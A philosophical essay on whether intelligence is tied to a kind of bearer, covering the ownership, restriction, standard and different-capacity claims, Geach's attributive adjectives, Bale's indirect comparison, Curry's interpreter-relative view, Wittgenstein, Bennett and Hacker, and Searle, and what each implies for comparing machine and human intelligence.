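# Whether intelligence must belong to a particular kind of bearer, and what this means for claims about machine superintelligence

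## What does it mean to say that intelligence belongs to a kind of thing?

People call humans, other animals and machines intelligent, and often compare them with one another. Someone in a park might say, "This dog is intelligent." Some people seriously predict that "This machine is more intelligent than any human" will be true of an artificial intelligence (AI) system within years. The two sentences look alike, but the conditions that would make each one true are very different.

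People call a dog intelligent if it learns a new command in a few tries or works out how to lift the latch on the garden gate. They are comparing it with other dogs, so it doesn't matter that it can't count to twenty. Researchers have often judged animals by a less favorable standard. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes how they compare animals with a human infant or child, or set tasks that happen to suit human strengths.

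More conditions must hold for the sentence about the machine to be true. The machine must have intelligence, and its intelligence must be the same thing that humans have, or it could not have more of it than they do. There must also be some way to tell which of two very different things has more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* likewise separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether they can approach or pass the human level.

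The *bearer* of intelligence is the thing that someone calls intelligent, such as a person, a crow, a computer program or perhaps a group. Its *kind* is the sort of thing it is, such as human, animal or computer (older texts say "genus"). A bearer belongs to many kinds at once. A border collie is also a dog, a mammal and a living thing, and the same collie may be dim for a collie but bright for a dog.

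For a long time philosophers had little reason to ask which kinds of things could be intelligent. In modern philosophy, according to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), "intelligence" was nearly a synonym for "reason", a human capacity to comprehend the regularities of the world. Newer approaches treat it as a collection of cognitive abilities that one can quantify and model, and that an animal or a computer could also have. One current disagreement is whether the word kept its meaning through this change.

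### Four claims

"Intelligence belongs to a kind of thing" can mean at least four things.

The *ownership claim* is that intelligence is always the intelligence of something, just as a limp is always someone's limp. Nearly everyone would accept this, including people who agree on little else in the debate. The artist James Bridle, quoted in The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023), denies that intelligence is something that exists and writes instead of many ways of "doing" it. This view is still compatible with the ownership claim, because doing intelligence requires something that does it.

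The *restriction claim* is that only certain kinds of things can be intelligent. Illness works this way in everyday speech. A dog or an oak can be ill, but a car that will not start is "ill" only as a joke. Descartes held a strong version of the claim, on which no nonhuman animal has any intelligence. A current version concerns machines. In *AI*, a piece for the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) writes that AI performs tasks but cannot think, and that its name is misleading. A Long Now Foundation essay opposing this view describes critics for whom a model cannot be an intelligent entity no matter what it does. A machine that passed some test would give these critics no reason to change their minds, because they are not predicting that machines will fail it.

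The *standard claim* is that how much ability it takes to count as intelligent depends on the bearer's kind. Reading the newspaper is remarkable for a four-year-old but not for a forty-year-old. What counts as tall depends on the bearer's kind in much the same way. Designers of intelligence tests build this into their scores. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount how the psychologist Alfred Binet compared each child's raw score on his 1905 test with the scores of children of the same age. When Lewis Terman brought the test to the United States, he had to revise it because the norms for French children did not fit American ones. Modern IQ scores still give a person's position relative to some larger group.

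The last claim, the *different-capacity claim*, is that "intelligence" names different capacities in bearers of different kinds. Similarly, "sharp" names different properties in a knife and a cheddar, so people don't ask which is sharper. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an official note on artificial and human intelligence, comes close to this view when it objects to the assumption that the word can be used in the same way for both.

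Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, hopes that the different-capacity claim is wrong. Chen says that either "more intelligent" means the same thing when someone compares two AI agents as when someone compares two people, or two concepts share one word. Chen grants that a science can work with two. Computer scientists measure an algorithm's complexity by the time or space it uses and a neural network's complexity by its number of layers, and both usages have been useful in their fields. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose method Chen borrows, found that some people used "probability" to mean the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, while others used it to mean a long-run frequency. Carnap thought no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" could also name two concepts, but these examples don't establish that it does.

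| Claim | What it would imply for comparing humans with machines |
|---|---|
| Ownership: intelligence is always the intelligence of something | Very little. Whoever compares must say which two things they are comparing. |
| Restriction: only certain kinds of thing can be intelligent | If machines are not among those kinds, a machine could outperform every human and still have no intelligence to compare. |
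| Standard: how much ability counts depends on the kind | "Intelligent for a machine" and "intelligent for a human" do not rank the two. A ranking needs a measure that ignores kinds. |
| Different capacity: the word names different capacities in different kinds | "More intelligent than a human" has no single meaning. One can still compare results on a given task. |

### How the claims come apart

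The restriction, standard and different-capacity claims are all about bearers, so anyone who makes them assumes that intelligence always has an owner. But one can make that assumption without accepting the claims. Speed is always the speed of something, yet anything that moves can have it, such as a horse or a comet. Similarly, one can accept that all intelligence has an owner and still think that anything could be the owner.

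Standards can also vary by kind while all kinds are still ranked on one scale. An example is the old formula for IQ, which Legg and Hutter attribute to the psychologist William Stern. Stern took a child's mental age, meaning the age at which a normal child performs equally well, divided it by the child's true age, and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like a twelve-year-old scores 120, and so does a five-year-old who performs like a six-year-old. The two children are equally bright for their age, but the older one is six years ahead in mental age. The formula works only because children of all ages are placed on the same scale. Psychologists have since dropped the notion of mental age, but the logic of the example still holds. Children of five and ten can attempt many of the same problems, but it is less obvious what the shared problems would be for a child and a program.

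The view that only certain kinds of thing can be intelligent is compatible with almost any other view about intelligence. Someone might hold that only living things are intelligent and also that all living things, from flatworms to humans, can be ranked on a single scale. Someone else might hold that any kind of thing can be intelligent, but that intelligence is a different capacity in each kind.

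The restriction claim and the different-capacity claim are easy to confuse because both get in the way of ranking a machine above a human, but they differ in what they imply about the sentence "this machine is intelligent". The sentence is false if the restriction claim is right and machines are not eligible, but it may well be true on the different-capacity claim, in a sense of "intelligent" that does not apply to people. Answering the restriction claim means showing that intelligence does not require life, consciousness, or whatever else the critic says it requires, whereas answering the different-capacity claim means showing that the same ability is at work in machines and people.

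Even if all three of these claims are false, there may not be a common scale, meaning one measure that ranks bearers of different kinds as metres rank fleas and elephants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This definition doesn't specify a kind of bearer, and they apply it to dogs, octopuses and AI systems alike, but they deny that all of these can be ranked on a single scale. There are a great many possible goals and environments and, they argue, no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, might give it a very different number. If they are right, a machine and a human can both be intelligent in exactly the same sense without there being a general answer to which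 is more intelligent.

### The opposing view

The view opposed to the restriction, standard and different-capacity claims is that intelligence is a capacity one can define without mentioning any kind of thing. Such a *bearer-neutral* definition is meant to apply to anything. Legg and Hutter are the best-known defenders of this view. They want one measure of intelligence for humans, dogs, flies, robots and disembodied programs such as chatbots, so they require that the definition not depend on particular senses, environments or goals, or on whether the hardware is silicon or neurons. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

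They consider using a separate test for each kind of thing, as is done for children and adults. They reply that this works for humans of different ages but fails for entities that differ profoundly in their senses, speed and surroundings. They also reject anything like IQ for machines. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes as technology advances, so a machine's score relative to that population would keep shifting even if the machine stayed the same. This is a good reason to want an absolute measure but not a reason to think that one exists, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weighting applies fully here.

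Two archaeologists, Desmond and Haslam, raise a different objection in *What is intelligent life?* They hold that "intelligence" is a label humans gave to a mix of separate traits that helped their own ancestors thrive. A ground squirrel that chews old rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur strikes people as clever, but the same squirrel freezing in front of a car does not. On their account, the squirrel is following an inherited routine that usually keeps it alive in both cases, and people judge the two differently because of what they expected. This makes intelligence relative to whoever is judging, rather than to the kind of thing being judged. Desmond and Haslam decline to say that each species has its own intelligence, because they think the phrase brings too many assumptions with it.

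Desmond and Haslam's account of where the concept came from may be right, but it seems weaker as an argument that the concept cannot apply to other kinds of things. The unit called the foot was based on the human body, yet people measure ships in feet. But the foot is a fixed unit, and their point about the jumble of traits is a reason to doubt that intelligence has one.

People who discuss superintelligence mostly take the bearer-neutral view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He defines a superintelligence as any kind of intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually seen as the stage before superintelligence, as a system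 able to learn and carry out "almost any intellectual task that a human can do". Definitions of both terms vary.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, so calling something a superintelligence doesn't mean that it is very intelligent for a machine. A chess program from the 1990s may have been brilliant for a program of its time, but it fell far short of superintelligence. Whether a machine qualifies also wouldn't change if all other machines were just as capable. The word differs in this way from "intelligent" in the remark about the dog, where the speaker implicitly compares the dog with other dogs.

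### How little the ownership claim settles

Of the four claims, ownership is the one people think of first, and it is close to trivial. Intelligence is a property or an activity, and properties and activities belong to things. This would still be true if cognitive work became a commodity, because some system would have to do the work even if buyers did not care which one. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such a market, in which buyers can get cognitive work from interchangeable suppliers, much as they buy electricity.

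It can be hard to say which thing has the intelligence. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) treats intelligence as a property of agents in contexts and uses the case of Otto, a man who relies on a notebook. If we count how often Otto reaches his goal in some period with the notebook and without it, we can check the claim that Otto with the notebook is more intelligent than Otto without it. Groups raise the same difficulty. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the tradition of mental testing takes individuals as its unit, whereas Desmond and Haslam note that people have located intelligence in ant nests, shoals of fish and nation-states.

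Two accounts of superintelligence both accept that intelligence has a bearer, but they disagree about how to restrict what that bearer can be. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) allowed that a superintelligence might be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and left open whether it would be conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they "are not intellects", and one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, describe artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent than large organisations of humans, which implies that organisations have intelligence. They also count large collectives of AI agents among the possible routes to superintelligence.

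The ownership claim, that all intelligence belongs to some kind of thing, does not imply that there is one kind of thing to which all intelligence belongs. Similarly, everyone at a wedding has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of all the guests. Confusing the two claims can make the ownership claim look stronger than it is. Anyone who wants to conclude that machines cannot be intelligent, or cannot be more intelligent than people, has to argue for one of the other three claims or against the common scale.

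## Is "intelligent" a word like "tall", whose standard depends on the kind of thing?

The standard claim is that how much ability it takes to count as intelligent depends on the bearer's kind. This is partly a claim about how an adjective works, and many other adjectives seem to work the same way. An expensive sandwich costs less than a cheap car, but their prices can still be compared. Similarly, the standard claim could be true and a machine could still be more intelligent than any human. Whether the claim allows this depends on which other adjectives "intelligent" resembles.

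### A test for adjectives

In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Peter Geach (1956) divides adjectives into two groups. He calls adjectives like "red" *predicative*, because something is a red house exactly when it is both red and a house. "Big" is what he calls *attributive*, because "a big flea" can't be split into "big" and "a flea" in the same way. If it could, a big flea would also be a big animal, since every flea is an animal, but no flea is a big animal.

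Geach also described two people looking at a distant object. One can see that it is red but not what it is. The other is colour-blind but has sharper eyes, and can see that it is a car. Between them they know that it is a red car. They could not learn in this way that it is a good car, because neither could find out that it is good before knowing what it is. Geach concluded that "good" is attributive too, and that things are good or bad only as things of a particular kind.

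Suppose a border collie called Moss learns faster than most dogs but more slowly than most collies. "Moss is an intelligent dog" is true. If that sentence meant "Moss is a dog and Moss is intelligent", then, since Moss is also a collie, it would follow that "Moss is an intelligent collie", which is false. By this test, "intelligent" is like "big", because its standard depends on the noun it describes.

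The two-observer example gives a less clear result. Suppose a researcher has a record of an unknown subject's attempts at fifty puzzles, while a colleague knows that the subject is a dog. The researcher can't say whether solving thirty of the fifty is clever, because it might be poor for an adult human and astonishing for a dog. But she can see which puzzles it solved and whether it solved more than another unknown subject did. It is hard to think of a similar record for goodness that an observer could read before knowing whether the thing was a car, a poem or a stomach.

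### What does the test detect?

Geach never explained what it means for a description to "split up". Rind and Tillinghast, in *What Is an Attributive Adjective?*, find two possible explanations in his examples. One is that an adjective is attributive if combining it with a noun breaks an ordinary rule of inference, as in the argument that a big flea is a big animal because fleas are animals. The other is that an adjective is attributive if it cannot be true or false of anything without a noun, either stated or implied by the context.

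Rind and Tillinghast think attributive adjectives are the ones that need a noun. They point out that the good car example breaks no rule of inference. If "that distant object is good" were a complete statement, and "good" kept the same meaning throughout, then a good distant object that was a car would be a good car. But they think "that thing in the distance, whatever it is, is good" doesn't yet state anything. They also show that strange nouns could break the rules of inference, as strange adjectives could. They invent the noun "nort", which reverses the adjective in front of it, so that a red nort is something that isn't red. In a language with this noun, "red" could fail the inference test even though it worked exactly as it does now.

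The case of Moss suggests that "intelligent" breaks the rule of inference, but it is much less clear that the word needs a noun. Pigden's *Geach on 'Good'* argues against Geach with the example of a castaway on a distant planet who finds that something keeps supplying wholesome food. Pigden thinks the castaway can reasonably call the supplier good, at least from an egocentric point of view, without knowing whether it is a human, an alien, an animal or "an intelligent cactus". If the food arrived just before each mealtime, the castaway might also conclude that the supplier was intelligent without knowing what it was.

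Someone who thinks the standard always depends on a class could reply that the context supplies a class even here. A person who says "there's something big in the garden" is comparing it with the things usually found in gardens. The castaway may be making a comparison with things in general, most of which, like rocks and puddles, don't solve problems. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot, because "things in general" is a class that includes both humans and machines.

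Pigden's main objection is that one adjective can have both uses. Someone may think that a nuclear missile is a good missile, because it would reach its target, and also think that it is bad, without meaning that it is bad at anything. On Pigden's rough definition, a good X is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are supposed or required to be or do. Something that is good, with no noun attached, is or does what *things* are required to be or do. Because both uses involve meeting requirements, he thinks "good" is not two words that happen to sound alike. If "intelligent" is similar, then "intelligent for a dog" and plain "intelligent" are both proper uses, and the case of Moss shows only that people sometimes mean the former.

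Danielsson (2007), in *On Geach on Good*, defends Geach against several critics. He argues that many apparent exceptions are easy to rephrase. For example, someone who is good at singing is a good singer, and apples that are good to eat are good things to eat. On his reading of Geach, "this is a good car" is true or false only if the thing is a car. But he suggests that it might have been better to start from "better than" instead of "good". This suggestion is the most useful for the question of superintelligence, because "more intelligent than any human" is a comparison.

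### "Is tall" and "is taller than"

Linguists call adjectives such as "tall" and "intelligent" *gradable* because things can have the property to different degrees. On a common analysis, "Ann is tall" means that Ann's height is above some standard, which the context helps to set. It often does so through a *comparison class*, the group against which the speaker judges Ann. The speaker can name the class, as in "tall for a six-year-old", or leave the listener to guess it. "Ann is taller than Ben" doesn't involve a standard. It means only that Ann's height is greater than Ben's, so it can be true when both are short. Bale (2008), in *A universal scale of comparison*, notes that "intelligent" behaves the same way, since "Seymour is more intelligent than Mary" doesn't imply that Seymour is intelligent.

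Kinds are a common and convenient source of standards, but a speaker can compare something with any group that the listener will recognise. The trainer of a puppy class who says "that one's clever" is probably comparing the puppy with the others in the room. The claim that the standard depends on the kind of thing is therefore a little too narrow as an account of how people talk.

Some gradable adjectives have the same standard for different kinds of things. A thimble or a bathtub, for example, is full when it can hold no more. Linguists call these adjectives *absolute*, and they call adjectives like "tall" *relative*. "Intelligent" is usually relative, since a dog can have some intelligence without being an intelligent dog. In the phrase "intelligent life", though, the standard seems fairly fixed. Finding a bacterium on another planet that was unusually intelligent for a bacterium would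 not count as finding intelligent life.

The difference between "big" and "bigger" explains why we can call a flea big and still measure size on a single scale. As Danielsson describes it, fleas, elephants and planets can all be ordered by physical size, and "big" picks out different parts of that order depending on what people are talking about. A big flea is above the standard for fleas and a small elephant is below the standard for elephants, but the elephant is still far bigger.

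"Intelligent for a machine" and "intelligent for a human" could likewise mark two different points on one scale. Then the standard claim would be true, and "this machine is more intelligent than any human" would still have a clear meaning. The standard claim would describe where people draw lines on the scale, and drawing them elsewhere would not change any machine's position.

### Why "good" is different

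Danielsson argues that "better than", unlike "bigger than", does not place all things in a single order. A good knife is sharp and comfortable to hold, but these qualities do not make a poem good. If someone asks whether this knife is better than this poem, the natural response is "better for what?" There may be an answer once someone specifies in what respect. The knife is better for cutting string, and the poem may be the better present. Danielsson also thinks that "a better life" and "a better world" are not two applications of one general relation.

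Geach uses an analogy to show that "good" can have one meaning even though the features that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good. To square 2 you multiply it by 2, and to square 3 you multiply it by 3. The multiplier changes, yet "square of" has a single meaning, and every number has a definite square. If "intelligent" worked like this, it might mean something like "good at the mental work that a thing of this kind has to do". It would then have one meaning for dogs and programs, so the different-capacity claim would be false, but there might still be no way to rank a dog against a program.

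The claim that the standard for "intelligent" depends on the kind of thing threatens the idea of superintelligence only if the word works like "good" rather than "tall". A thing's kind affects whether it counts as tall, but not whether it is taller than something else. With "good", the kind affects the comparative too, so "better than any poem" is incomplete when said of a knife. If "intelligent" works the same way, "more intelligent than any human" would also be incomplete. It wouldn't be meaningless, because a speaker could add "at proving theorems" or "at planning", but every such claim would have to specify in what respect one thing is more intelligent than another.

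There is some evidence that "intelligent" is closer to "tall" than to "good". Every knife could be a good knife, but not every six-year-old could be tall for a six-year-old. Likewise, it sounds odd to say that every dog is intelligent for a dog. This suggests that the standard for "intelligent" depends on how other members of the class perform, whereas the standard for a good knife depends on what knives are for. Geach says that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means, but people can notice that one dog is cleverer than the rest without knowing what dogs are for.

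On the other hand, people hesitate over whether a crow is more intelligent than a dog, but not over which is taller. One explanation is that intelligence, like goodness, has no common scale. Another is that "intelligent" is a *multidimensional* adjective, one that depends on several measurements. "Big" is multidimensional when applied to cities. If one city covers more land and another has more inhabitants, there is no answer to which is bigger until someone chooses between land and population. But a city with more land and more inhabitants than a village is bigger, whichever measure matters more. If "intelligent" is like this, only some comparisons across kinds will have clear answers.

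The way people talk cannot settle whether a common scale of intelligence exists. People said "hotter" and "colder" long before anyone had a thermometer, and many would have said, wrongly, that an iron railing on a winter morning is colder than the wooden fence beside it. Temperature did turn out to have a scale, though it didn't always match their judgments. It could equally turn out that people have been calling one thing "more intelligent" than another when the two have no common measure.

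### Comparing positions in two classes

People can also compare two things by their positions in separate rankings. Bale calls this *indirect comparison*, and his examples include "Esme is more beautiful than Einstein is intelligent", which is easy to understand even though beauty and intelligence have no common unit. "Seymour is taller than he is wide" is a *direct* comparison, because height and width can both be measured in feet.

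On Bale's account, we make an indirect comparison by first ranking the relevant people by beauty and, separately, by intelligence, giving those who tie the same place. We then convert each place into a number between 0 and 1, with higher places getting higher numbers. The sentence about Esme and Einstein is true if her number for beauty is higher than his for intelligence. This explains why Esme must be at least very beautiful if the sentence is true and Einstein was very intelligent. Nothing similar follows from the sentence about Seymour, because he could be very wide and still rather short, as long as his height exceeded his width.

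Bale thinks that direct and indirect comparisons share one underlying meaning, partly because Italian, German, Québec French and Romanian also use the same comparative word or ending for both. He proposes that direct comparisons take the same two steps as indirect ones, but that feet and inches give the rankings for height and width an identical structure. A phrase such as "for a boy" removes the effect of the measurements. Suppose Seymour is five feet tall, average for a boy his age, and four feet wide. He is taller than he is wide, but he is not taller for a boy than he is wide for a boy, because his width is far more unusual than his height.

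The same method can compare a dog with a human. A dog at the 95th percentile of dogs gets a number of about 0.95, and a human at the median of humans gets about 0.5, so the dog is more intelligent for a dog than the human is for a human. The numbers match the percentiles only approximately, because dogs or people who tie share one place in Bale's ranking.

A dog's being more intelligent for its kind than a human is for theirs implies little about which of the two is more intelligent. Suppose a test of a hundred problems suits both species, and almost all dogs score between 5 and 15 while almost all humans score between 50 and 90. The dog scores 14 and the human scores 70. If the test measures intelligence, the human is much more intelligent, even though the dog is more intelligent for its kind. If no such test is possible, the question of which is more intelligent overall has no answer. The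 dog would still rank higher among dogs than the human does among humans, because that comparison only requires ranking each within its own species.

Even Bale's separate rankings require any two members of a class to be comparable, so that one has at least as much of the property as the other. This is plausible for height, but less obvious for intelligence in dogs if one dog is brilliant at following scents and another at opening gates. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that there is no non-arbitrary way to weight different goals could therefore apply within a kind as well as between kinds.

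A position in a ranking also doesn't show how far apart the things ranked are. A program that is slightly better than its rivals and one that is a thousand times better both come first. Linguists have other ways to analyse indirect comparisons, and *Measurement and interadjective comparisons* (2011) argues that Bale's proposal is rather limited. But no analysis can combine two separate rankings into one without further information about how they line up.

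A program that is "remarkable for a computer" can be mistaken for one that is "more intelligent than a human". Suppose that a program writes a passable sonnet when no other program can. It is the best of the programs at writing sonnets, while a poet who writes an equally good sonnet is about average among poets. It is fair to call the program's sonnet the more remarkable achievement. A journalist might then leave out "for a computer" and report that the program is more intelligent than the average poet, although the two sonnets are equally good.

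People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook how capable something is because it is ordinary for its kind. A person who could instantly multiply two eight-digit numbers would be a prodigy. A pocket calculator that does this is ordinary for a calculator, but it is still much better than people at multiplication. Similarly, a machine that outperformed every human at everything could seem unremarkable if there were millions like it.

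### Who sets the standard?

Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that when people call each other smart or stupid, they are judging how good someone is, comparatively, at solving the intellectual problems that an interpreter (whoever is judging, often the speaker) considers worth solving. He says these judgments always involve a comparison, because smart people are those who solve problems better than most of their peers.

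Part of the evidence comes from Usenge in Kenya, where more than 95% of children suffer from parasitic illnesses. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children there on their knowledge of herbal remedies and gave them standard intelligence tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning scores, and children who knew more about remedies tended to do worse on vocabulary in English, the language of their schools. Many families did not particularly value Western schooling, and by their standards the clever children were often those who skipped school to learn a trade.

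Curry imagines a Usenge girl whose uncle calls her intelligent, while a teacher from San Jose does not. Curry thinks neither is wrong. The girl is intelligent for her uncle and unintelligent for the teacher, and both are objective facts. Her abilities are real and don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, but they count as intelligence only relative to somebody's idea of an intelligent person.

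So Curry makes the standard depend on the interpreter. Context matters because it affects which problems interpreters care about and which peers they compare someone with. In the example, the uncle and the teacher reach opposite verdicts about the same human child, so the kind of bearer can't explain their disagreement. If Curry is right, the kind of thing someone is judging cannot by itself determine what counts as intelligent.

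This relativity also affects comparisons. Average scores on intelligence tests rose sharply during the twentieth century, so a person today probably has a higher IQ than their grandparent had. Curry argues that this doesn't make the person smarter overall, because the grandparent prepared for different problems. Many psychologists would disagree. People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and these psychologists take the statistical factor behind this pattern, known as *g*, to measure intelligence on a single scale. Curry replies that ordinary judgments such as the uncle's would then be systematically mistaken, but takes no position on what *g* itself measures.

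A reader can accept most of Curry's evidence and still deny that intelligence is relative. The uncle and the teacher could agree that the girl knows a great deal about remedies and little English vocabulary, but disagree about which kind of knowledge deserves the word "intelligent". At least one of them may be using the word too narrowly. Whether or not intelligence is relative, anyone comparing two people has to say which problems matter.

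Curry's account concerns comparisons among people, so applying it to machines extends it. On the extended version, "this machine is more intelligent than any human" could be true for an interpreter who cares about proofs and false for one who cares about comforting a frightened child. "Intelligent" then resembles "good", since the comparison is incomplete until someone specifies a respect. But the respect is a set of problems, and it need not mention a kind of thing. An interpreter who cares about proofs can give the same theorems to a mathematician and a program and count how many each proves.

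## Can only living or conscious beings be intelligent?

According to the restriction claim, a program is the wrong sort of thing to be intelligent, no matter how many theorems it proves. Defenders of the claim disagree about what the right sort is. Some say it must be alive or behave like a living thing. Others say it must be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing. Others think intelligence comes only from systems too complex for any engineer to build.

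### Words for living things

In remark 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, can we say that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. He was answering an imagined critic who accused him of thinking that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein held that the meaning of "pain" depends on how people and animals show it, such as by crying out or favouring one leg, though he didn't deny that people can hide pain. Nobody can say what it would be for a stone to show pain, so "the stone is in pain" is more like a sentence that nobody knows how to use than a false report.

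This list includes neither thinking nor intelligence. Wittgenstein discusses thinking in remark 360, where someone protests that a machine surely can't think. He asks whether this is an empirical statement and answers that it is not. We say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, although he adds that we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. He had made a similar point in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in the 1930s. Livengood and Sytsma's *Empirical Investigations* quotes the passage, in which he compares "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" People are inclined to answer that a machine can't have toothache, and Wittgenstein asks whether they mean that no machine has had it so far. They don't mean that, and their answer isn't based on having checked.

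Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, apply remark 281 to brains in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006). They object when neuroscientists write that the brain decides, believes or remembers, because in their view the person does these things. They call the mistake the *mereological fallacy* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) because it ascribes to a part what only the whole can do, like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the book they were defending, such statements about brains are "devoid of sense" rather than false.

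The point about parts and wholes doesn't exclude machines. An aeroplane is itself a machine, and Bennett and Hacker say outright that people who ascribe thought to a computer don't commit this fallacy. If a robot could think, the point would only require us to ascribe the thinking to the whole robot rather than to its processor.

They also object to the idea that computers think. To calculate literally, they say, one must grasp a range of concepts, know and follow rules, and understand the operations. A slide rule produces the product of two numbers without calculating it, and a filing cabinet stores letters without remembering them. They think a computer is no different in these respects, and that saying a slow computer is "thinking things over" is just a manner of speaking.

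The slide rule was a better comparison for the computers of 2006 than it is for current ones. Bennett and Hacker themselves say knowledge consists of abilities, and that an animal shows what it knows by how it acts and responds. We would say that a girl understands multiplication if she can do the sums, explain them, find the mistake in a friend's homework and work out how many tiles will cover a floor. A slide rule can do only the sums, and needs someone to move it. Current language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can often do all four in writing. Bennett and Hacker could reply that the girl also walks on floors and that her understanding shows in the rest of her life. That is true, but requiring this sets a much stricter standard than grasping some concepts and following some rules.

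Wittgenstein's wording also allows for whatever behaves like a living human being, without saying that it must have flesh or a pulse. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. Humans and Martians trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then psychologists from both planets find that very different mechanisms produce the behaviour. It would be strange to conclude that one of the two species had never been intelligent. Block does think that mechanism can matter, and he denies that a machine would be intelligent if it held a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. But the Martians work out their replies, even if they do so differently from us.

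Wittgenstein doesn't say how much likeness to a person is enough. A language model resembles a person when it answers a question but in few other ways, since it doesn't flinch, eat or grow up. These differences are a strong reason not to say that it is in pain, because creatures show pain through behavior such as flinching. They are a much weaker reason not to call it intelligent, because people judge intelligence largely by how someone solves problems, answers questions and corrects mistakes, all of which can be done by letter. So even a reader who finds remark 281 convincing about toothache has less reason to accept a similar restriction on intelligence.

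The other reply is that usage changes. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss. He replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But he also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Such talk did become common, though people still contradict it.

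A change in usage doesn't settle much, though, because a word can spread to new cases either by acquiring a new meaning or by keeping its old one. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations, and it acquired a new meaning when people gave the name to machines built for the same work. "Swan" kept its meaning when Europeans saw black swans in Australia and learned that some swans are black. If "intelligent" has spread to machines as "computer" did, the restriction claim may still be true of the older sense, but if it has spread as "swan" did, the claim is false. Counting how often people call machines intelligent can't show which has happened.

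Bennett and Hacker can therefore accept Turing's prediction with little change to their view. They say people could agree to call a brain conscious, although this would be a secondary use that depended on the ordinary one, and they see no benefit in it. Hacker's earlier *Men, minds and machines* (1990) likewise holds that many expressions apply "literally or primarily" only to human beings and creatures that behave like them. "Primarily" is much weaker than "only", because a word can still be true of something in a secondary sense. A healthy diet, for example, really is healthy, in the secondary sense that it keeps people healthy.

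### Searle and the observer

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has no intelligence of its own, however it behaves. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the distinction behind his view. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them, so Searle calls them *observer-independent*. Money and marriage are *observer-relative*, because they exist only as long as people have certain attitudes. A banknote, for example, is money only as long as people treat it as money.

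Searle argued that computation, like money, depends on observers. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post critical of him, quotes his example. When Searle adds 2 and 2 in his head, he is adding whether or not anyone thinks he is. When his pocket calculator does the same sum, its circuits go through a series of electrical states that count as addition only because somebody can interpret them that way.

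Preston reconstructs the reasoning behind this. Combined with what Searle says about thought, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A computation is a manipulation of symbols according to their form, or *syntax*.
2. Nothing in the physics of a device makes one of its states a symbol. Someone has to treat it as one.
3. So whether a device is computing depends on an observer.
4. What a thought is about does not depend on an observer. If I am thinking about Kansas City, I am thinking about it whatever anyone else makes of my brain.
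5. So computing cannot be enough for thinking.

Searle's argument about observers goes further than his better-known Chinese room argument. In the latter, he imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle accepts here that a computer follows a program, but concludes that following one is not enough for understanding. In the argument about observers, he denies that the computer, considered by itself, is following a program at all.

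In 2014 Searle used these ideas against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle grants that a computer without consciousness could fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. But he thinks real malice requires consciousness, so such a computer could not set out to destroy us from malice.

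Searle allows that something nonliving could be intelligent. He compares a future artificial brain to an artificial heart, which pumps blood even though it contains no heart muscle, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. An artificial brain would have to produce consciousness, not merely model it. Searle says that we don't yet know how much of the brain's biochemistry this would take, and that completely different materials might work. In an interview with Almond (2009), he said that whether a computer can think depends on what one means by "computer" and "think", and took thinking to mean conscious thought.

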